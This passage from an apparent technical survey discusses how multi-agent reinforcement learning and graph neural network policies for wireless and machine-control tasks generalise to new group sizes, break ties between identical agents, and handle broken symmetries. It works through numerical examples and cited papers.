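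The successful design did not really generalize from groups of ten to 200 users, since the small network had trained on every size. That training took little computation because the network considered one user at a time and could get the correct answers by solving an equation. The experiment also dates from 2022 and involved no reinforcement learning. The main networks trained directly on the equations for bandwidth and reliability, whereas a designer with only a reward signal would have to learn the scaling law by trial and error.

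### Which large set corresponds to a small one

*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) states the condition more generally, in terms of which large sets should count as equivalent to a given small one. The larger set could be the small set padded with zeros, or the small set with every member duplicated the same number of times. A model is compatible with one of these equivalences if it gives equivalent sets the same output. If it is also continuous, so that nearby sets of any size get nearby outputs, its outputs converge as sets drawn from the same source grow.

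Summing the encoded entities gives the same result after zero-padding, provided the encoder maps a zero entity to zero, but not after every entity is duplicated. Averaging them gives the same result after duplication but not after padding. Taking the maximum also gives the same result after duplication, but the maximum is continuous only under a strict measure of distance between sets, because a single extreme entity can change it.

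Levin and colleagues fed larger and larger sets of normally distributed numbers to untrained sum, maximum and mean networks. The outputs of the sum and maximum networks diverged, while the mean network's output converged with an error that fell as 1/√n, where n is the size of the set.

They then trained networks with about the same number of weights on sets of one size and tested them on larger sets. The mean generalised best when the target was a statistic of the distribution that the points came from, and the maximum did best when the target was the largest distance of any point from the origin, as the theory predicts. The best aggregator therefore depends on the task. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which applies the theory to networks that take other networks' weights as input, also stresses that the target function must respect the chosen equivalence.

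The tower's rule satisfies neither equivalence directly. Duplicating every user should halve each user's power, but n times a user's power should stay the same. A mean network can therefore learn that product, and the output layer can divide it by n. The totals will then be approximately right, and normalising makes them exact.

Liu, Yang and Han (2025), in *Learning Wideband User Scheduling and Hybrid Precoding with Graph Neural Networks*, conclude that simple pooling generalises without attention when the same-parameter same-decision (SPSD) property holds. The property holds if entities with identical inputs should get identical decisions. They studied a base station with many antennas that aims separate signals at its users, a task in which the property holds for antennas but not for users. Networks with simple pooling carry over well to new numbers of antennas, but poorly to new numbers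 of users.

Treating identical users identically isn't enough to make a policy correct for a new number of devices. The tower's rule does this, yet its mean version still allocates 13.3 units to four users. The property may help a designer choose an aggregator, but the output layer still has to follow the task's scaling law.

### More devices in a larger area, or in the same one

A group can grow in two ways. If a network operator extends coverage to a new town, the number of devices rises but each device has about as many neighbours as before. If more people crowd into the same stadium, each device has more neighbours and more interference. A test of size generalisation can use either kind of growth, and the first is much easier for a policy that depends on nearby devices.

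Eisen and Ribeiro tested the easier case in *Optimal Wireless Resource Allocation with Random Edge Graph Neural Networks*. They trained a network with only 40 weights to control power for 50 transmitter–receiver pairs, using policy-gradient estimates that needed no channel model. They tested it on 75 and 100 pairs, enlarging the area in proportion, and it nearly matched networks trained at those sizes. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025) also reports good transfer in a similar test, after training on 100 users and keeping the density at 8 users per square kilometre.

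Garcia Camargo, Wang and Ribeiro (2026), in *Scalability of Graph Neural Network Policies in Wireless Communication Networks*, prove a bound for this case. A graph network with L layers, each reaching K links away, gives a device an output that depends only on devices within L·K links. Cut a small network out of a large one, and a device deep inside the small one gets the same output in both. Only devices near the edge lose part of their neighbourhood. On a regular grid of m devices, the error bound is proportional to

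(2√m · LK + L²K²) / m,

which falls roughly as 1/√m. With three layers that each reach one link away, 84 of the 100 devices in a 10 × 10 grid lie within three steps of the edge, but only 564 of the 2,500 in a 50 × 50 grid do. This is a reason to train on a moderately large network.

Real devices don't sit on a grid, so the full bound adds a term for how far their positions deviate from a grid. That term doesn't shrink as the training network grows. The bound compares outputs rather than rewards, so it shows only that a device will act much as it did in the small network, which is useful if that is still the right action.

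In the simulations, the average device had about six neighbours at every size. Separate networks were trained on 500, 1,000 and 1,500 devices and run on up to 2,500. The network trained on 1,500 stayed closest to the power budget at 2,500, though it did slightly worse than the others on 500 devices. The budget was equal to the number of devices, so the power available per device was constant. With such a budget, the mean version of the tower's rule is the correct one, and these results can't show how the networks would perform under a fixed budget.

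Fewer tests add devices while keeping the region the same size. *Graph Neural Networks for Resource Allocation in Multi-Channel Wireless Networks* (2025) trains a network on 10 transmitter–receiver pairs and tests it on 15 to 30 in a region of the same size. *Graph Neural Networks for Resource Allocation in Interference-limited Multi-Channel Wireless Networks* (2025) later tests the same design and reports that a network trained on 9 pairs, when tested on 36, achieved 99% of the highest total rate that the design achieved in that setting. This figure measures the loss from transfer, not the distance from the optimum.

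In *Graph-based Algorithm Unfolding for Energy-aware Power Allocation in Wireless Networks*, Li, Verma and Segarra (2022) varied both the number of users and the number of base stations. Their neural network has ten blocks that imitate the steps of a classical optimisation algorithm. One version reuses its weights in every block, and the other gives each block its own. They trained both versions on 8 users and 4 stations, with each station covering one square kilometre. The scores measure data sent per unit of energy, summed over users.

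| Users | Stations | Users per station | Reused weights | Separate weights | Lead of reused weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 6.87 | 6.83 | 0.5% |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 9.07 | 8.97 | 1.1% |
| 18 | 9 | 2 | 15.74 | 15.66 | 0.5% |
| 48 | 16 | 3 | 33.15 | 32.27 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 16 | 6.25 | 38.82 | 34.63 | 12.1% |

The two versions perform almost equally at the training size and with 18 users at the same density. The gap between them grows as the density rises, and is largest with 100 users at three times the training density. It also grows with the number of users, since at three users per station it is larger with 48 users than with 12. Comparing the two versions on only 8 users would have given a designer little reason to prefer either.

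The version with reused weights also beat the classical algorithm by 11% at the training size and by 29% with 100 users. But Li, Verma and Segarra didn't retrain it at the larger sizes, so the comparison doesn't show how much performance it lost in the transfer.

### Rewards and values that grow with the set

Reinforcement learning adds its own scaling problem, because the critic's predictions can change with n even when the best actions don't. If each of ten machines earns 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the team's value is 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. With a hundred machines, it is 10,000.

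Shared resources complicate this. Suppose the tower's reward is the total data rate under its 1/gain rule and the channels never change. With gains of 1, 2 and 4, the total rate is 8.24 and the value is 824. Duplicating every user gives six users, but they share the same 10 units, so the total rate rises only to 11.69 and the value to 1,169. For the larger group, a critic that averages over users still gives 824, and one that adds up a fixed value per user gives 1,648. Both are wrong, so the critic needs the budget per user as an input, just as the policy did.

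The way reward scales with the number of agents can differ between similar tasks. In the navigation task that Li and colleagues used for their mean-field algorithm, the reward adds up one distance for each of N landmarks, so it tends to grow with N. In their ball-pushing task, the reward depends on the ball's distance from its target and from the nearest agent, with no such sum. Their critic averages over agents in both tasks. Averaging does no harm while N is fixed, because the rest of the network can compensate for a constant factor, but the choice matters if one critic has to work for several values of N.

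Growing values affect training in several ways:

- **Large groups dominate the loss.** An error of 5% is 50 for the ten machines and 500 for the hundred. Critics usually minimise squared error, so the larger group counts a hundred times as much.
- **Exploration changes.** Some algorithms choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is a fixed temperature. If the gaps between the Q values grow with n, the policy becomes more deterministic in large groups. An algorithm that simply picks the action with the highest Q is unaffected when all values are multiplied by the same positive number.
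- **One entity's contribution gets lost.** If repairing one machine is worth 1 and the team's value is 10,000, a critic that is wrong by only 1% can be off by 100 times the effect it needs to detect.

Dividing the reward by n fixes the first of these problems and often the second. It doesn't fix the third, because it shrinks the value and the contribution equally. If the task provides separate rewards for each entity, those address the third problem more directly. Another option is value decomposition, which learns a value for each agent and adds them up, so the total grows with the team. This suits rewards that are sums over agents.

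Dividing the reward by n is safe only if the policy can't change n. If the tower can disconnect users, a reward equal to the average rate encourages it to drop those with weak channels, since that raises the average even when it lowers the total. Dividing by a fixed number, such as the group's size at the start of the episode, removes this incentive.

### How quickly the mean-field limit becomes accurate

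A policy computed for a mean-field model, which assumes infinitely many agents, can run in a group of any finite size, but in a finite group the fraction of agents in each state fluctuates. If each machine is independently broken with probability 0.2, the broken fraction has a standard deviation of 0.13 with ten machines, 0.04 with a hundred and 0.013 with a thousand.

Li and colleagues bound the errors that these fluctuations cause in training. For both the critic and the policy network, the bound on the squared error includes a term proportional to 1/√N, which halves when the number of agents quadruples. Other terms depend on the number of training updates and the width of the networks. The 1/√N term dominates when there are few agents, but beyond some number, adding agents helps only if training also runs longer. The 1/√N rate may be pessimistic, because the squared error of an average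 of N independent samples is proportional to 1/N. Squaring the 1/√n rate of Levin and colleagues gives the same scaling.

These bounds describe how well the algorithm learns the infinite-population problem. They don't cover how much performance a policy loses when a team of N agents uses it. That loss can be substantial in small teams, particularly near a capacity limit.

Suppose a plant has enough repair crews for exactly 20% of its machines. In the infinite population, exactly 20% are broken, so no machine waits. With ten machines and two crews, three or more machines are broken 32% of the time, and on average 4.8% of all machines are waiting for a crew. This share falls roughly as 1/√N, to about 1.6% with a hundred machines and 0.5% with a thousand. Because the infinite-population model has no queue, planning with it doesn't determine which machine to repair first, but with ten machines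 that choice comes up about a third of the time.

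## Identical devices that must act differently

Suppose three broken machines have the same readings and the plant has two repair crews. One machine has to wait, but an equivariant network gives all three the same output. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) states the general rule that an equivariant network can't produce an output with less symmetry than its input. More training data or a wider network won't change this.

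### The XOR game

In the XOR game, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and score 1 only if their choices differ. If both use a shared policy that plays 0 with probability a, their average score is 2a(1 − a), which is at most 0.5, when a = 0.5. Training moves a to 0.5 from any starting point, because the slope of the average score, 2 − 4a, is positive below 0.5 and negative above it.

With separate weights, tossing a coin is no longer a stable solution. If agent 1 plays 0 with probability ½ + ε and agent 2 plays 0 with probability ½ − ε, the score is ½ + 2ε². Any such difference between the agents raises the score, so training widens it until one agent always plays 0 and the other always plays 1.

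Methods such as QMIX, which combine each agent's own action values into a team value, have a further problem even without weight sharing. They require the best joint action to consist of each agent's own best action. If agent 1's values favour 0, the method can't represent (1, 0) as optimal, although it is. If neither agent has a preference, all four joint actions get the same team value. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that no such method can represent the game's payoffs, and in its experiments QMIX and two related algorithms all failed to fit them. Agents with separate values could still happen to pick a winning pair, but those values would misrepresent the payoffs.

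### More devices, lower odds

The same difficulty arises when n identical devices have to spread out over n radio channels. If they share a policy that picks channel k with probability pₖ and choose independently, they all pick different channels with probability n! · p₁p₂…pₙ. This probability is largest when every pₖ is 1/n, where it equals n!/nⁿ.

| Devices and channels | Chance that all choices differ | Share of channels with exactly one device |
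|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 44% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.036% | 39% |

How much this matters depends on the reward. If the team gets a reward only when every device has its own channel, a shared policy is nearly useless with five devices. If each channel carries data whenever exactly one device uses it, random choice still achieves 41% of the best result with five devices, and at least about 37% with any number of devices.

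Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which sharing weights is exponentially worse than using separate policies. An even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team scores 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. Separate policies can always score 1. A shared policy that plays 0 with probability θ scores 2θ^(n/2)(1 − θ)^(n/2) on average, which is at most 2/2ⁿ. For ten agents that is about 0.002.

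With more than two agents, though, this game depends on the labels, because the reward specifies which agents belong together. If any half of the agents may play 0, ten agents that each toss a fair coin succeed about 25% of the time, and this chance falls only as 1/√n. Most of the exponential loss in Zhong and colleagues' example therefore comes from the reward's dependence on labels. Interchangeable devices can also suffer an exponential loss. In the channel game, their probability of success is n!/nⁿ, which shrinks roughly as e⁻ⁿ.

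Ties also occur in tasks that last many steps. In Bridge, a small grid game in *Revisiting Some Common Practices*, two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge that only one can cross at a time, so one has to step aside. Agents with a shared policy averaged a reward of −0.64, while agents with separate policies reached the best possible score, −0.48. The gap is smaller than in the one-step game because the agents can keep trying until random choices leave one on the bridge and the other beside it. Their observations then differ, so the shared policy can choose different actions for them.

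### Nearly identical users

Exact ties are rare when devices report continuous readings, but near-ties cause similar trouble. The tower's 1/gain rule gives identical users identical power, so it has the same-parameter same-decision (SPSD) property. Two transmitters that interfere with each other may or may not have it, depending on their power. Let h be the gain from each transmitter to its own receiver, g the gain to the other's receiver, and P the maximum power measured in units of the noise. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on user scheduling, show that the pair has the highest total rate with both at full power if

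P < 2 / (√(h² + 4g²) − h),

and with only one sending if P is larger. When both gains are 1, the threshold is 1.62. Two transmitters with a power of 1 should both send, and two with a power of 10 should take turns. If the interfering gain falls to 0.1, the threshold rises to 101, and both should send at a power of 10.

The same issue arises when a base station chooses which users to serve. It can send separate signals to several users at once if their channels differ enough, but two phones side by side have almost the same channel, so their signals interfere. The station should serve only one of them if that channel is strong and neither if it is weak, so it should treat the two phones the same only when the channel is weak.

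Suppose the station can serve two of three users. A and B stand together, and C is elsewhere. A symmetric network scores A at 0.90, B at 0.89 and C at 0.60, and the station picks the two highest scores. It serves A and B, but the right choice is C and either A or B. To get this right in a single pass, the network would have to score either A or B above C and the other below it, although A and B have nearly the same inputs. Neural networks compute continuous functions, so this is possible only if the scores change very steeply with the inputs, and it is impossible if the inputs are equal.

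Liu and colleagues fix this by choosing users one at a time. The first network scores every user, and the station selects the one with the highest score. Each later network receives the same channels plus marks on the users already chosen. Once A is marked, the inputs for A and B differ, so the second network can lower B's score because a user with the same channel is already being served. Selecting the highest score is a discontinuous step, so the whole system can do what a continuous function can't.

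In an ordinary cell this made little difference, because few of the simulated users had similar channels. When 30 users stood in a square of 10 by 10 metres, 100 metres from the station, the sequential version achieved a higher data rate than the single network, and the gap grew with the number of users the station could serve at once. Both versions beat the other methods in the test.

The sequential version is slower than the single network, taking 179 milliseconds instead of 112 with 60 candidate users on an ordinary processor, though a classical algorithm took more than nine seconds. It also uses a separate network for each pick, so it can't serve more users at once than it has networks. Liu and colleagues trained it directly on the formula for the data rate, so the result doesn't show how easily reinforcement learning would find the same solution.

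A designer can test in advance whether identical entities should receive the same decision in a given task. Liu and colleagues suggest copying one entity's data onto another and running a trusted algorithm on the result. If the two entities receive the same decision, the property holds for that input. The answer can differ between strong and weak users, or their equivalents in other tasks, so the test is worth repeating on both.

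### Ways to break a tie

| Remedy | What devices exchange before acting | What settles a tie | Group sizes it can run on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Nothing | The label | Only those with familiar identifiers |
| Acting in sequence | Each action, one after another | Place in the sequence | Any, with more rounds |
| Central controller | Every observation | A coin toss or the list order | Any |
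| Shared random numbers | One number each, all at once | The draw | Any |

The simplest remedy is to add each agent's index to its observation. No two agents can then have the same observation, so one shared network can treat each agent's observations as a separate case. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such a network can represent any collection of individual policies. They describe this as a proof that training converges to optimal policies, but the proof shows only that an optimal shared policy exists.

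*Revisiting Some Common Practices* tested agent identifiers on ten StarCraft maps. Adding them to a shared network raised its median win rate on nine maps, including from 35% to 89% on a map where five marines face six. The shared network with identifiers also outperformed separate networks on all ten maps. The paper recommends always giving the policy agent-specific information. But StarCraft units usually stand in different places, so exact ties between them are uncommon, and the gains may come from something other than breaking ties, such as stable roles.

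Training without identifiers can also become unstable. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed identifiers from a team of agents and found that the agents failed to coordinate. Because every agent had the same policy, small disturbances moved them all in the same direction and produced large, persistent noise in the updates.

Identifiers bring back the dependence on labels that a symmetric policy was meant to remove. A rule such as "take the channel with your own number" works for any group numbered 1 to n. But if a group of seven shrinks to devices 1, 3 and 7, and there are three channels, device 7 has no channel until someone renumbers the group. Identifiers can also be unfair. If two identical transmitters should take turns, a policy that always switches on transmitter 1 achieves the best total rate, 3.46 in the earlier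 example, but transmitter 2 never sends anything.

**Acting in sequence.** If each agent observes the actions of those before it, the probability of a joint action becomes

π(a₁ | o₁) · π(a₂ | o₂, a₁) · π(a₃ | o₃, a₁, a₂) · …

If the devices in the channel game choose in turn, the first can pick any channel and each later one any free channel, so the team always succeeds. With four devices, 24 of the 256 joint actions win. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices*, a sequential policy learned all 24, while separate policies settled on one. The researchers drew a new random order at every training step so that the network wouldn't rely on one order. In a StarCraft battle of two marines against one enemy, the sequential policy learned to have one marine shoot at a time. The enemy turned towards whichever marine had just fired and went back and forth between them until it died, without reaching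 either.

Having devices choose actions one at a time requires one round of communication per device and slows training in large teams. It also requires an order, which a central computer can supply. Without a coordinator, identical devices have to agree on who goes first, which is the same problem as in the XOR game.

Even with every observation, an equivariant central controller that samples each device's action separately averages at most 0.5 in the XOR game. To do better, it has to make one choice for the whole group, for instance by picking devices one at a time as the scheduler does. If two scores are exactly equal, the program will normally take the first device in the list. This doesn't reduce the total reward, and a random draw makes the choice fair.

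**Shared random numbers.** Devices without a coordinator can draw lots. Each one picks a random number and broadcasts it, and everyone sorts the numbers. If five devices draw 201, 17, 93, 140 and 66, the first takes channel 1, the fourth channel 2, the third channel 3, the fifth channel 4 and the second channel 5. The only risk is that two devices draw the same number. With k-bit numbers, n devices all draw different ones with probability

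(1 − 1/2ᵏ)(1 − 2/2ᵏ) … (1 − (n − 1)/2ᵏ).

If five devices each draw a random 8-bit number, the probability that all five numbers differ is (255 · 254 · 253 · 252)/256⁴ ≈ 0.96. If each device instead picks one of five options independently at random, the probability that all five choices differ is only 0.038. With 16-bit numbers, the probability rises to 0.9998 for five devices but is only 93% for a hundred. With 32-bit numbers, the chance that any two of a hundred devices draw the same number is about one in a million.

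Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, derive an equivalent formula and argue that no protocol with k broadcast bits per device can do better. That claim is slightly too strong, because two devices that broadcast one bit each succeed half the time by sorting, but 75% of the time if they also toss private coins whenever their bits match. Their broader point is sound and rests on older computer science results, which they cite, showing that identical processors following a deterministic rule can't break a symmetry between them.

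A symmetric network keeps its advantages when it also receives random numbers. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) relies on a theorem by Lawrence and colleagues, which shows that the gains in generalisation remain when the network takes an auxiliary variable as a second input, provided the network is equivariant in both inputs together. For devices, this means attaching each random number to its device and reordering them together. The chance of any outcome then doesn't depend on how the devices are labelled, even though each draw treats them differently.

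### Random ranks inside an attention network

Patil and colleagues built drawing lots into a policy network, which they call Diamond Attention. At every time step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1, adds it to its observation and broadcasts it. When agent i computes attention over the team, the network masks every agent whose number is lower than i's. It does this by adding −∞ to that agent's attention score, which makes its weight zero. The network does not mask attention to parts of the task, such as landmarks or enemies.

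If three agents draw 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, the first attends to no teammate, the third attends to the first, and the second attends to both. All three use the same weights but process different information, so they can choose different actions. In the XOR game, the agent with the higher draw can play 0 and the other can play 1. The agents act simultaneously, so a lower-ranked agent has access to its higher-ranked teammates' observations but not their actions.

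The researchers compared this network with two altered versions, one with no mask and one that replaced the mask with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. They also tested MAT, a transformer in which agents act in sequence, and several standard algorithms. The table gives success rates. For the XOR rows, the researchers sampled actions from the policy.

| Test | Random ranks | No mask | Dropout | MAT |
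|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, two agents | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| XOR, three agents and three actions | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| XOR, trained with two agents, tested with three | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| StarCraft, training map | 0.83 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| StarCraft, larger map without retraining | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Can't run |

The XOR results match the theory. Without ranks, the agents do exactly as well as random choice. At one point Patil and colleagues call their method the only one to reach 1.0, but their results show that MAT does too.

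The third row shows a failure of size generalisation. A policy trained with two agents has learned how to act with zero or one teammate ranked above it. The third agent has two, and it always picked an action that a teammate had already taken, which is worse than guessing. Attention may contribute to this, because its weighted average doesn't encode how many teammates went into it. Giving each agent its rank as an explicit input would be simple to try. With five agents and five actions, the network didn't learn to coordinate at all, even with extra rewards along the way. Only 3.8% of random attempts earn the main reward, so the network has few successes to learn from. Patil and colleagues accept that the architecture is also part of the cause, given how MAT performed.

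The network was also trained on teams of four in two simulated tasks and tested without retraining on teams of two to eight. In one task the agents spread out over landmarks, and in the other they collected food that reappeared at random places. The network did better than two other methods that accept any team size, but in the food task the version without a mask did about as well as the full network. Agents in that task were always at different distances from the food, so they had no tie to break. Attention over a set was what allowed the network to handle new team sizes.

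In the StarCraft test, the network trained on battles with two stalkers and three zealots on each side, then fought battles with three stalkers and five zealots. It won half of these, while the versions with dropout or no mask won none. The researchers conclude that the structure of the random ordering, and not randomness in general, makes coordination transferable. One pair of maps is weak evidence for this, especially as units in a battle rarely have identical observations. The mask may instead help by varying the number of teammates an agent attends to. In a team of five, an agent attends to between zero and four teammates, so it trains with groups of different sizes. The failure of dropout is some evidence against this explanation, since dropout also hides information at random, but dropout is normally switched off after training.

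On the training map, the full network won 83% of battles while every other method won all of them. Patil and colleagues suggest that it was learning a more general solution. They also had to replace the network's last attention block with simpler layers so it could handle a different number of enemies.

Each agent needs every other agent's number within the same time step, so the method depends on synchronised communication, although the paper says in one place that it doesn't. Agents also draw new numbers at every step, so two devices can swap roles in the middle of a task unless their first actions have already made their situations different. Keeping the same number for a whole episode would avoid this.

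### When a private convention fails: the lever game

All of these remedies require the devices to break the tie in the same way. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when they don't. In its example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they earn the amount it pays, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9.

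Two agents that train together will agree on one of the nine levers with reward 1, say lever 7, and earn 1 every time. Another pair may have agreed on lever 4. When agents from different pairs meet, each has in effect chosen one of the nine at random, so they match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 by choosing the 0.9 lever, which is the only one they can both single out without prior agreement.

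Here the symmetry is between levers, not between agents. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the result in those terms. A policy that is equivariant to renumbering the nine equal levers must give them equal probability. If both players choose the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise pick one of the nine at random, they earn

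0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

on average. This is 0.11 at q = 0 and 0.9 at q = 1, so the best symmetric policy always takes the 0.9 lever. In the XOR game, the symmetric policy was a handicap because the agents could have agreed on roles. Strangers have no such agreement, and the symmetric policy is the right one.

Hu and colleagues' training method, other-play, randomly renumbers the levers for each agent in every episode. A convention such as "choose lever 7" therefore fails during training, as it would with a separately trained partner. Agents trained this way chose the 0.9 lever in training and with separately trained partners. Agents trained the ordinary way earned 1 in training but failed with separately trained partners.

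Symmetric training can still settle on a bad policy. Against a partner who picks any of the ten levers at random, a lever that pays 1 is worth 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever only 0.09. In the formula above, the slope is negative whenever q is below about 0.11, so a learner that starts there drifts towards guessing among the nine levers that pay 1. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) finds that a large enough bonus for random behaviour makes a simple learning algorithm converge to the same equivariant policy from any starting point, but that policy can be very poor, even compared with other symmetric ones. In a small game from the paper, two players earn 2 if they match on either of two equivalent actions, −2 if they pick different ones, and 1 if either player takes a third, safe action, which corresponds to the 0.9 lever. Strangers who guess between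 the first two actions average 0, so they should take the third.

In the card game Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, but teams can develop private signals based on particular colours. Other-play agents averaged 23.9 points out of 25 with their training partners, but only 15.3 with other agents trained by the same method. Muglich and colleagues averaged their agents' networks over ten of the 120 ways to rearrange the colours, which makes the policy exactly equivariant to those ten. Their agents scored 16.1 with separately trained partners, and this 0.8-point gain is no larger than the uncertainty in the two averages. The share of games lost outright fell from 31% to 20%.

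The numbering itself can serve as a convention, since two strangers who see the same numbers on ten equal levers may both think of lever 1. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) prevents this in a test for language models by showing each player the levers in a separate random order that stays fixed over several rounds. Players can then use the game's history to coordinate, for example by staying with a lever once they have matched on it.

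Agents trained with other-play can still fail to coordinate, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows with a two-round game in which two players each choose between two equal levers. Each player learns the other's first choice before the second round, and a mismatch costs a point. If the players match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and both plans are optimal under other-play. An agent that learned to repeat and one that learned to switch will therefore always mismatch in the second round after matching in the first. If the first choices differ, the players can't agree on whose choice to copy, because that would require two identical agents to act differently.

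## Devices that only look interchangeable

A plant has two machines with identical readings. Switching on machine A gives a reward of 1 per step, but switching on machine B gives −1 because B has a worn bearing that no sensor measures. A policy that treats the machines alike switches each one on with the same probability p, so its average reward is p − p = 0 per step. A policy that can tell them apart can get a reward of 1 per step by switching on only A.

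Drawing lots solves the XOR game but doesn't help here, because it matters which machine runs. A policy that switches on one machine at random picks B half the time and still averages 0. It needs information about the machines that a random number can't provide.

A device's features can omit its battery wear, hardware version or place in the network. Swapping two devices with identical features in a simulator would reveal such a difference, because the reward would change. The designer then has to judge how much the difference matters and what to do about it.

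### Fitting the average of different tasks

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2023) derives the minimum error of an invariant model that has to give one output to inputs whose correct answers differ. The output with the lowest squared error is the average of those answers, weighted by how often each input occurs. The remaining error is the variance of the correct answers, which neither more data nor a wider network removes.

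For the two machines, the values of switching on are 1 and −1, so the average is 0 and the variance is 1. The variance measures prediction error, which is not the same as lost reward. If the machines earned 3 and 1, the variance would still be 1, but the average would be 2, so the policy would correctly switch both on. If eight of ten machines earn 1 and the other two lose 1, the average is 0.6. A symmetric policy runs all ten and earns 6, while running only the eight profitable machines would earn 8.

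The weighting matters if the training data come from an old controller. If nine in ten logged runs were on machine A, the average value of a run is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The model then predicts that running both machines will earn 1.6, but running both earns 0.

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on a robot arm that learned from demonstrations, using a policy that mirrors its action whenever the scene is mirrored. This symmetry is correct for stacking a triangle on a cube but wrong for pushing a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. If a fraction c of the tasks is stacking, the theory predicts a success rate of at most 0.5 + 0.5c, or 75% for an even mix. The policy's measured success rates closely followed this limit, while an ordinary network did about equally well on every mix.

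The loss can be smaller when the inputs are similar but not identical. In another of their experiments, a network that ignored quarter turns and reflections had to recognise printed digits. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the theory predicted 50% accuracy on each. The network reached 63% on 6s and 76% on 9s, probably because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. Similarly, a worn machine may run a little warmer than a new one, and a symmetric policy can use that difference.

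### How a local error spreads through the values

In a task with many steps, an error about one situation also affects every situation that leads to it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, bound the total effect. They compare the true task N with a symmetric task E, whose rewards and transition probabilities are the true ones averaged over the symmetry (here, over all re-indexings). Let ε_R(s, a) be the difference in reward between the two tasks. Let ε_P(s, a) be half the sum of the absolute differences in next-state probabilities, and V_max the largest possible return. Then

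δ(s, a) = ε_R(s, a) + 2γ · V_max · ε_P(s, a),

max |Q\*_N − Q\*_E| ≤ max δ / (1 − γ).

The error from looking one step ahead with the averaged task instead of the true one is at most δ. Each further step back multiplies the existing error by γ and adds at most another δ, so the total is at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ).

For the two machines, running only A earns 1 per step in the true task and 0 in the averaged one. The transitions are the same in both tasks, so δ = 1, and with γ = 0.99 the bound is 100. The true value of running only A is 1 + 0.99 · 100 = 100, and its value in the averaged task is 0, so the difference equals the bound.

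The bound can also be very loose. For machines that earn 3 and 1, it is again 100, but the values differ by at most 1 and the symmetric policy is optimal. Small differences in transitions raise the bound even more. Suppose one machine breaks down in 3% of steps and the other in 1%, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then ε_P is 0.01, δ is 1.98 and the bound is 198, although no return can exceed 100.

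An earlier bound has the same weakness. *Leveraging Partial Symmetry for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) bounds the difference between the true value of a situation and that of its re-indexed copy. If re-indexing changes the reward by at most ε and the transitions by at most δ, under the paper's measure of distance, the two values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ). Swapping machines A and B changes the reward by 2, so this bound is 200. The true values, 100 for running only A and 98 for running only B, differ by only 2 because the policy can correct its mistake at the next step.

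### A gate between two networks

Chang and colleagues use the symmetry only where it holds. They train a symmetric critic Q_E and an ordinary critic Q_N, and a gate λ, equal to 0 or 1, chooses between them:

Q(s, a) = (1 − λ(s, a)) · Q_E(s, a) + λ(s, a) · Q_N(s, a).

If a gate λ switches between the averaged task and the true one in the same way, the bound becomes max (1 − λ)δ / (1 − γ), which is zero if λ = 1 wherever the symmetry fails.

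To find those places, the program trains two models, one symmetric and one unconstrained, to predict the next state from the same experience. Both can be accurate where the symmetry holds, but where it fails the symmetric model can predict only the average, so their predictions differ. The program tracks the mean and standard deviation of this difference and labels a state–action pair as asymmetric if its difference is more than κ standard deviations above the mean. The gate learns to predict these labels. If rewards may also break the symmetry, the models predict them too.

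The policy needs a second gate that depends only on the state, because the program couldn't otherwise compute the action probabilities its training method requires. This gate learns to switch to the ordinary policy if any action in the state looks asymmetric.

The designer has to choose the threshold κ, which requires guessing how common asymmetry is. A high threshold worked well for a simulated four-legged robot, but a low one worked better for a robot arm reaching for a target. In the hardest grid tests, Chang and colleagues replaced the threshold with a rule that labelled a fixed share of every batch as asymmetric, however small the disagreement.

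The 15 × 15 grid world is symmetric under quarter-turn rotations, but obstacles break that symmetry. With no obstacles, the gated method did as well as a strictly symmetric one. As the number of obstacles rose to 40, the strictly symmetric method deteriorated fastest and the gated method kept its lead.

The results on simulated robots were mixed, although the paper claims that its method consistently outperforms every baseline. The gated method was clearly best on the four-legged robot. On a robot arm with free orientation, it stayed stable while the strictly symmetric method became unstable or collapsed. On a one-legged hopper it learned fastest, but an ordinary network had slightly better final performance. On a swimmer with an almost exact symmetry, the strictly symmetric networks had the best final performance. The extra models and gates lengthen training, and the method gains little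 if the symmetry fails almost everywhere.

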